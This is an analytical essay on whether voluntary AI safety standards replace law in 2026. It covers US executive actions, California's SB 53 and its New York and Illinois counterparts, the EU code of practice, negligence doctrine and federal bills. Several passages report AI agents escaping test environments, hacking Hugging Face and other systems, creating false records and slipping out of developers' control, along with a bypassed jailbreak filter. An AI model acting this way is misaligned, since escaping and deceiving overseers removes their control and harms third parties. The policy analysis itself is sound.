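The best test so far of whether voluntary standards can forestall AI law is the American plan for an industry standards body under government supervision. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models, lasting up to 30 days. *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who found the order slightly weaker than expected. By July, the White House was considering a safety regulator after complaints about its recent curbs on new models, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026).

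Officials then circulated a draft order. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models, according to two people who had seen it, cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) describes the planned body as a public-private organisation that would supervise model releases. Progress had stalled by 28 August.

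Li attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while Stan attributes it to a lack of support for the draft inside the administration. Both may be right, since the two executives could have influenced officials.

Zuckerberg seems to have asked for less in private than the public dispute suggests. Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Zuckerberg objected to the plan for an AI regulator but did not ask Trump to scrap it. He wanted the regulator's appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach.

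Officials were still considering government action after the stall. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (mid-September 2026).

The draft order had already stalled when OpenAI confirmed the labs' plan for their own standards body on 15 September and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, so neither announcement can explain the stall. The labs may have started talking in August, since OpenAI said in September that they had been working together for several weeks. But the reports do not cite those talks as a reason for the stall, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight. They would be unlikely to ask for a regulator if they were trying to avoid one, unless they expected it to be weak.

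The voluntary plan may be having more effect now. According to Li, the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, and showed little interest in new AI rules before the November elections. If so, the labs partly control when the government acts, because they can take as long as they like to agree. This is the strongest sign in the episode that voluntary standards are replacing law, but it rests on unnamed sources.

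Basu concludes that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, had already observed that every binding AI review proposed in Washington ended up voluntary.

Governments often turn to voluntary programmes when they cannot get anything stronger. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxing energy to slow climate change, gave up within months and offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. Lyon warns that this teaches companies to resist, because an industry has more to gain from defeating a proposal if it expects a friendly programme afterwards. Companies that saw the 2026 draft order replaced by a one-page accord could draw the same lesson.

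While the labs were planning their body, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, as Stan reports. In the same week that details of the labs' plan came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman called at the UN Security Council for national and international standards. That counts a little against the view that the labs only want to avoid outside control, though the standards he called for would not necessarily be law.

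### Pledges as an argument against regulation

The clearest case of officials offering voluntary standards in place of regulation came before the accord. In its national policy framework of 20 March, the White House (2026) told Congress that it "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should instead rely on existing sector regulators and "industry-led standards".

This shows that the administration sees voluntary standards as a substitute for a new regulator, but not that the standards are why it decided against one. An administration that already disliked regulation would have reached the same conclusion without them, and may cite them mainly because they make its position easier to defend. When AI companies signed the accord, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, but that praise is open to the same doubt.

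It is harder to find a company that used its own pledge to defeat a particular AI bill. In the dispute over the draft order, Meta objected to the regulator itself and, as far as the reports show, did not offer a promise in exchange. Better evidence would be a legislator who dropped support for a bill because the labs had signed a pledge. Without such a case, researchers could compare similar bills from before and after a pledge, provided nothing else important had changed.

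Voluntary pledges do not always prevent laws. By August 2026, three states had passed laws on safety frameworks, even though most leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. Pledges seem more likely to matter where the government is undecided or is looking for a reason to wait.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Through pre-emption, federal law can override AI laws that states have already passed. If new regulation is also forestalled in Congress, voluntary standards could be left as the main control on frontier developers.

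The White House framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate the development of AI or penalise developers when others use their models to break the law. A state law that makes labs publish safety frameworks probably counts as regulating development, so it would be at risk of being overridden. Congress had not adopted the framework by July 2026.

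Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that a lab trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily follow fifty different sets of rules. According to the framework, AI development also affects foreign policy and national security, which are federal responsibilities.

These arguments support moving the rules to the federal level, but the framework would remove rules without replacing them. It calls for national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting the labs. It includes no federal duty to publish a safety framework and no federal power to stop a release.

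Pre-emption would also make it harder for a public disappointed by voluntary standards to go back to campaigning for regulation. In the United States, the public can now start with whichever state is easiest to persuade. If states could not regulate AI development, it could campaign only in Congress, which costs more. In the economic model, the industry could then offer weaker voluntary standards. A federal law that overrode state rules but set equally strong ones would avoid this problem.

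### The case for waiting

Defenders of voluntary standards can cite the same consumer cases. The CPSC spent years on blinds and saws, and at the end of 2025 it had no binding rule of its own for custom cords or saw blades, but the window-blind industry did produce a better standard. Lyon argues that politics often produces inflexible rules that cost more than necessary, while companies acting voluntarily can choose their own technology.

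Some of the slowness, however, comes from the preference for voluntary standards. Congress required the CPSC to show that a voluntary standard was inadequate before replacing it, and when the agency tried, window-blind manufacturers challenged it in court. It is a little unfair to impose such conditions on a regulator and then argue against having one because it is slow.

Regulators' lack of knowledge is a bigger problem. The CPSC had decades of experience with household products, and a court still found that it had set an arbitrary deadline for window blinds. An agency new to frontier AI would make worse mistakes, and it would depend on the labs for much of what it knew. This supports starting with rules that give the government information, such as requirements to report incidents and keep records, and deciding later which safeguards to require.

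A premature rule can also force labs to keep using a bad method. If a law had required every lab to copy Anthropic's classifiers of January 2025, they would all have had to keep running a compute-heavy filter that someone bypassed the next month. Even after Anthropic had a design that used much less compute, labs would have had to wait for the law to be amended, which might have taken longer than developing the new design.

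The table-saw proposal shows how a rule can avoid this by setting a result, such as a maximum depth of cut, and leaving the method to the manufacturer. But that requires a test everyone trusts. Engineers can measure a cut in millimetres, while AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure the strength of a safeguard. The lack of a trusted test is for now the best argument for letting voluntary work go first, as long as that work produces one.

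The work also needs a deadline, like the one Congress set for automatic garage door safety. By 1990 a private organisation, Underwriters Laboratories, had a standard to stop the doors from trapping people. According to the U.S. Code, Congress made the standard compulsory and gave the organisation until 1 June 1992 to require an additional protection. If it missed that date, the CPSC had to start writing its own requirement and finish by 31 October. Lawmakers could likewise give the labs a year to agree on a test for jailbreaks, and have a government agency write one if they fail.

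## How voluntary standards acquire legal force

Congress made the garage-door standard compulsory by writing it into a statute. Voluntary methods can also become binding in less direct ways, and frontier developers already face most of them.

| Source of legal force | AI example | What a developer risks by ignoring a recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | California's SB 53 | Little at first, but a fine if it breaks its own published framework |
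| Code that helps to show compliance | The EU's code of practice | It has to prove compliance in another way |
| Negligence | Lawsuits after an accident | An injured person can cite the method as evidence of carelessness |
| Official pressure | The US order of June 2026 | Officials may use other powers against its model |

### State disclosure laws

California passed the first American law on safety frameworks, SB 53, in September 2025. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer counts as large if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above the computing threshold with less revenue don't need a framework, but must still publish a short report on each new model,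 report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A shared library could supply those practices, but SB 53 would not require anyone to adopt them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

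Suppose the library recommends a filter for questions about dangerous pathogens. A developer can explain that it prefers another method. But if it writes the filter into its framework, it has to run it. If it quietly switches the filter off to save money, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

A developer can still change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would therefore have to explain publicly why it did so.

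New York and Illinois have closely followed California's law. New York's RAISE Act uses the same language on frameworks, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describe the main differences.

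| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks are due from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |
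| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

The biggest addition is the audit, which gives an outsider a reason to ask for evidence that a filter is running. California relies mostly on the developer's own account. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

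New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in 2025 that would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes. The state then replaced these requirements with California's approach. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

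A million dollars is a small sum to a company that spends billions on computing. The investigation and publicity that come with the penalty probably matter more.

SB 53 can also give legal force to federal advice. California's emergency services office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then choose to follow the guidance instead of those rules. Once the developer declares that choice, failing to meet the guidance breaks state law, even if the federal government meant the document only as advice.

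### What California's law has missed

The first serious test of SB 53 was the break-in at Hugging Face, and the state said that it fell below the reporting threshold. The definition of a "critical safety incident" helps to explain why. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
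- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the break-in. OpenAI's agents created some false records, but these would fit the last category only if someone showed that the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so their shorter deadlines alone would not have brought the break-in under their laws.

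State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 1047 would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Those duties might have exposed the weak test environment earlier, although an audit can miss things.

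*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assesses the law a year after it passed. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The bargain is meant to produce evidence for later laws, because writing rules too early may lock in bad methods, while waiting too long may leave people unprotected.

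Carnegie's team considers SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs to build a stronger system for evaluating models, ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The team wants the state to settle basic questions early, including how much detail frameworks should include and how officials should sort incident reports. One team member has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the California office that receives those reports, which suggests that few people have the relevant expertise.

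In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent checks, auditors stationed inside companies, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

On the same day, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of secure test environments and constant monitoring while failing to follow its internal policies. It also states that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

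If the court accepts this argument, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences without any AI statute, because a company that advertises a safeguard and does not use it may be deceiving its customers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously and that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. The state's claims are still only allegations, and a company could draw the unhelpful lesson that it should promise less.

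### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and protect the models against theft. The Act does not explain in detail how to do this, but a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains much of it.

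Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code. More than 1,000 companies, academics, civil-society groups and others could take part. The drafters released three versions for comment before the final one. Model providers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which some campaigners considered privileged access.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among about two dozen early signers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

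The safety chapter is much more specific than SB 53. A signer must write a framework, give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, and normally arrange for outside evaluation. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike in California, a signer may have to report a breach even if nobody is hurt.

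A signer can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The Commission then focuses on whether the company follows its commitments under the code, and can take those commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission suggests that it compare them with the code and explain the gaps, so Meta may end up making this comparison even though it rejected the code.

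This gives recommended methods considerable force but still allows developers to use better ones. If a library contained a filter that outperformed the usual approach, a developer could adopt it and submit the library's test results as evidence. Without such evidence, the usual approach would be the safest legal choice.

Signing does not protect a company from investigation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both signers, as soon as that month. The companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The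 Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the law would apply to a model on sale but not to some of the most dangerous moments in its development.

The code is separate from the EU's *harmonised standards*, though people often confuse the two. European standards bodies are writing the harmonised standards at the Commission's request, mainly for "high-risk" uses of AI such as software that ranks job applicants. A company that follows a finished harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but following the code creates no such presumption.

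The standards are years late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules they support. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Frontier developers' duties did not need a similar delay because the code of practice was ready.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the arrangement will control AI agents well. They credit the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse, a subject the Act itself covers relatively little. But they warn that the wide discretion the Act gives companies and the industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. They also doubt that governments have the expertise to supervise them.

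### Negligence and industry custom

A court may decide that a careful company would have used a safety technique even if no statute mentions it. In the United States, someone who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. What other companies do is evidence of what care requires. This evidence helps a company that did as much as its rivals and hurts one that did less, but it isn't conclusive.

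The classic decision is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard them had taken shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers. Their owners, like most at the time, had not supplied any.

The appeals court held the tug owners responsible even though most of the industry had also chosen not to carry radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap and worked well enough, and a tug towing barges could not easily escape a storm its crew had not expected.

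OpenAI told California that every major lab faces the same challenge. That reply would have the same weakness in a negligence case, where it would help show that the problem is hard but not that OpenAI had done enough about it.

In a later case about a runaway barge, Hand reduced the question to a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

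B < P × L

A shared library would change the first of these numbers, the cost of the precaution. Suppose a filter would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by half a percentage point, preventing an average of $25 million in losses a year. If a developer had to invent the filter itself at a cost of $40 million a year, leaving it out would be reasonable by this test. If a library entry reduced the cost to $20 million, leaving it out would be careless, although the danger had not changed.

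Juries do not work through such sums, and nobody knows the probabilities for AI this precisely. But an entry would still help an injured person by showing that the safeguard existed, that it worked for a competitor and that the developer could have known about it. It could also help prove causation, since a plaintiff normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests could meet that test, but one that stops 40 percent probably could not.

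Following a library would also give developers some protection in court. A jury is likely to be sympathetic to a developer that used a technique backed by two independent reviewers and a published test. The protection is weaker if the company knew something relevant that was not in the library, for example that its new model could evade the recommended filter.

American courts have traditionally given doctors more protection by judging them mainly against their profession's customary practice. AI developers would probably like similar treatment, but they have a weaker claim to it because they have no licensing system, long-established professional duties, or decades of records on what works.

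California's SB 813 creates a class of government-approved auditors whom labs may choose to hire. Moses reports that such an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues. An early draft would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The final wording is better for safety, because a company gets some credit for the audit but still has a reason to fix a danger that the auditor missed. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set criteria for the auditors.

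SB 53 adds to developers' other legal duties, including those under negligence law, without replacing them, so a company that has met every SB 53 deadline can still lose a negligence lawsuit.

The threat of liability might make labs reluctant to contribute, since sharing an improved filter after an accident could seem like an admission that the old one was inadequate. American rules of evidence partly address this concern by generally barring plaintiffs from using a company's later repair to prove that it was negligent. The rule would not protect a rival that had read about the repair and ignored it before its own accident. On balance, negligence law gives developers somewhat more reason to use a library than to worry about contributing to it.

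The library's managers could face lawsuits too. In 1984 a New Jersey patient, William Snyder, contracted HIV from a blood transfusion. Blood banks still had no direct test for the virus, and their trade association had not recommended an available substitute test that would have detected some infected donations. In 1996 the state's highest court upheld a verdict that made the association partly liable, because its influence over blood banks and regulators gave it a duty of reasonable care to patients. Other courts have been more reluctant to hold standard-setters responsible, but the managers of a library whose entries most labs followed should buy liability insurance and record why they rejected stricter methods.

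### Official pressure in Washington

The US executive order of June 2026 asked frontier developers to give the government access to their top models for up to 30 days before release. It called this a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement, so a company that declined would not formally break any rule.

Events in the same month made refusal look riskier. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

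The description is fair with respect to the companies' incentives. Like a licence applicant, a lab that has seen a rival's products disappear for nearly three weeks will want some sign of approval before its own launch. But a true licensing law states what an applicant must prove, how long officials have to decide and where to appeal. Labs have none of these protections. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about how it tests models, according to The Information.

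Officials can act this way within days, while California took more than a year after SB 1047's veto to bring a law into force. They can also adapt their requests to the latest model. But outsiders can't tell whether officials ask the same of every company, or whether the safeguards they insist on work. If officials tested models against published library entries, developers could prepare in advance and the public could judge the requirements.

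Informal pressure also depends on who is in office. If an administration loses interest and stops asking, companies would have no duty to continue.

### The federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

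- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

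The state laws can punish a company for breaking its framework, but they set no standard that a model must meet before release. These bills would mainly add the power to block a release. A regulator with that power would need to define adequate protection in a way it could defend. It could use a well-maintained library as a starting point, much as the first federal car-safety rules drew on existing standards.

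Legal power alone would not be enough. Commenting on another proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a compulsory government test has little force if testers cannot block a release and a developer may go ahead once the testers' deadline passes. The requirement would then depend on the testers' capacity to keep up. The institute also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents were reportable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly warns that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

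None of the three proposals has become law, and they would face a White House that prefers industry-led standards and no new regulator.

### When the regulated write the rules

Legislatures can act faster when they build on voluntary practice. California passed SB 53 about two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, and the law's findings describe publishing a framework as an established industry best practice that some developers followed too inconsistently.

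The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That argument is persuasive for methods such as jailbreak filters, which may be out of date within a year, but less so for basic duties that should not change with each new model, such as keeping test agents off other people's computers.

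The disadvantage is that companies can influence both the practice and the law that relies on it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. Lobbyists also urged states to pass similar laws to create a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, but companies also benefit if those laws require little of them.

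Holding companies to their own promises also discourages specific promises. Suppose one lab promises to run ten named tests before every release, while another promises "appropriate testing". If both run only nine tests, the attorney general can fine the first lab but would struggle to prove that the second did anything wrong. The lab with the more specific promise takes the greater legal risk, so its lawyers will advise it to copy its rival's wording.

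A minimum standard would remove much of that temptation. Lawmakers could require each developer either to use the library's core safeguards or to explain, with test results, why its alternative is at least as good. British companies already follow a similar "comply or explain" rule for how their boards operate. The AI requirement would be stricter than SB 53, which lets a developer describe its approach to best practices without showing that its methods match them.

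If a library's entries can acquire legal force, people outside the labs need a substantial role in writing them. Publishing drafts, as the EU did, lets a smaller developer object to a requirement that only Google can afford, and lets a biologist point out a danger that a filter misses. The drafters should answer serious objections in writing, because a court or regulator may later want to know why they chose a weaker method.

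Comments are not enough if the labs hold all the votes. The American National Standards Institute has a useful rule that no single interest group should make up more than a third of the committee that approves a safety standard. On a library's committee, frontier developers could hold a third of the seats, and groups such as independent researchers, business customers, insurers and public-interest organisations could hold the rest. The labs would still supply most of the technical knowledge, but they would have to persuade some of the other members to get anything approved.

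The law also has to specify which version of an entry applies. If it refers to whichever version is current, the library's managers can change people's legal duties without a vote in any legislature. Federal agencies in the United States avoid this by adopting a particular edition of a private standard, so later revisions have no legal effect until the agency approves them. But an AI rule tied to one edition could soon require a filter that no longer works.

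A review date is a workable compromise. A regulator could adopt one edition for a year and then have to renew, update or drop it. If a safeguard failed before then, the regulator could suspend it at once. A California law already requires developers to review their frameworks every year, and requires a state agency to recommend updates to its main definitions annually. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting themselves, which would prevent the industry from delaying an update by failing to agree on one.

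Binding entries should also be free to read. ISO charges for its AI management standard, which is tolerable while certification is voluntary, but it would be hard to justify fining a small developer for breaking a rule it had to pay to read.
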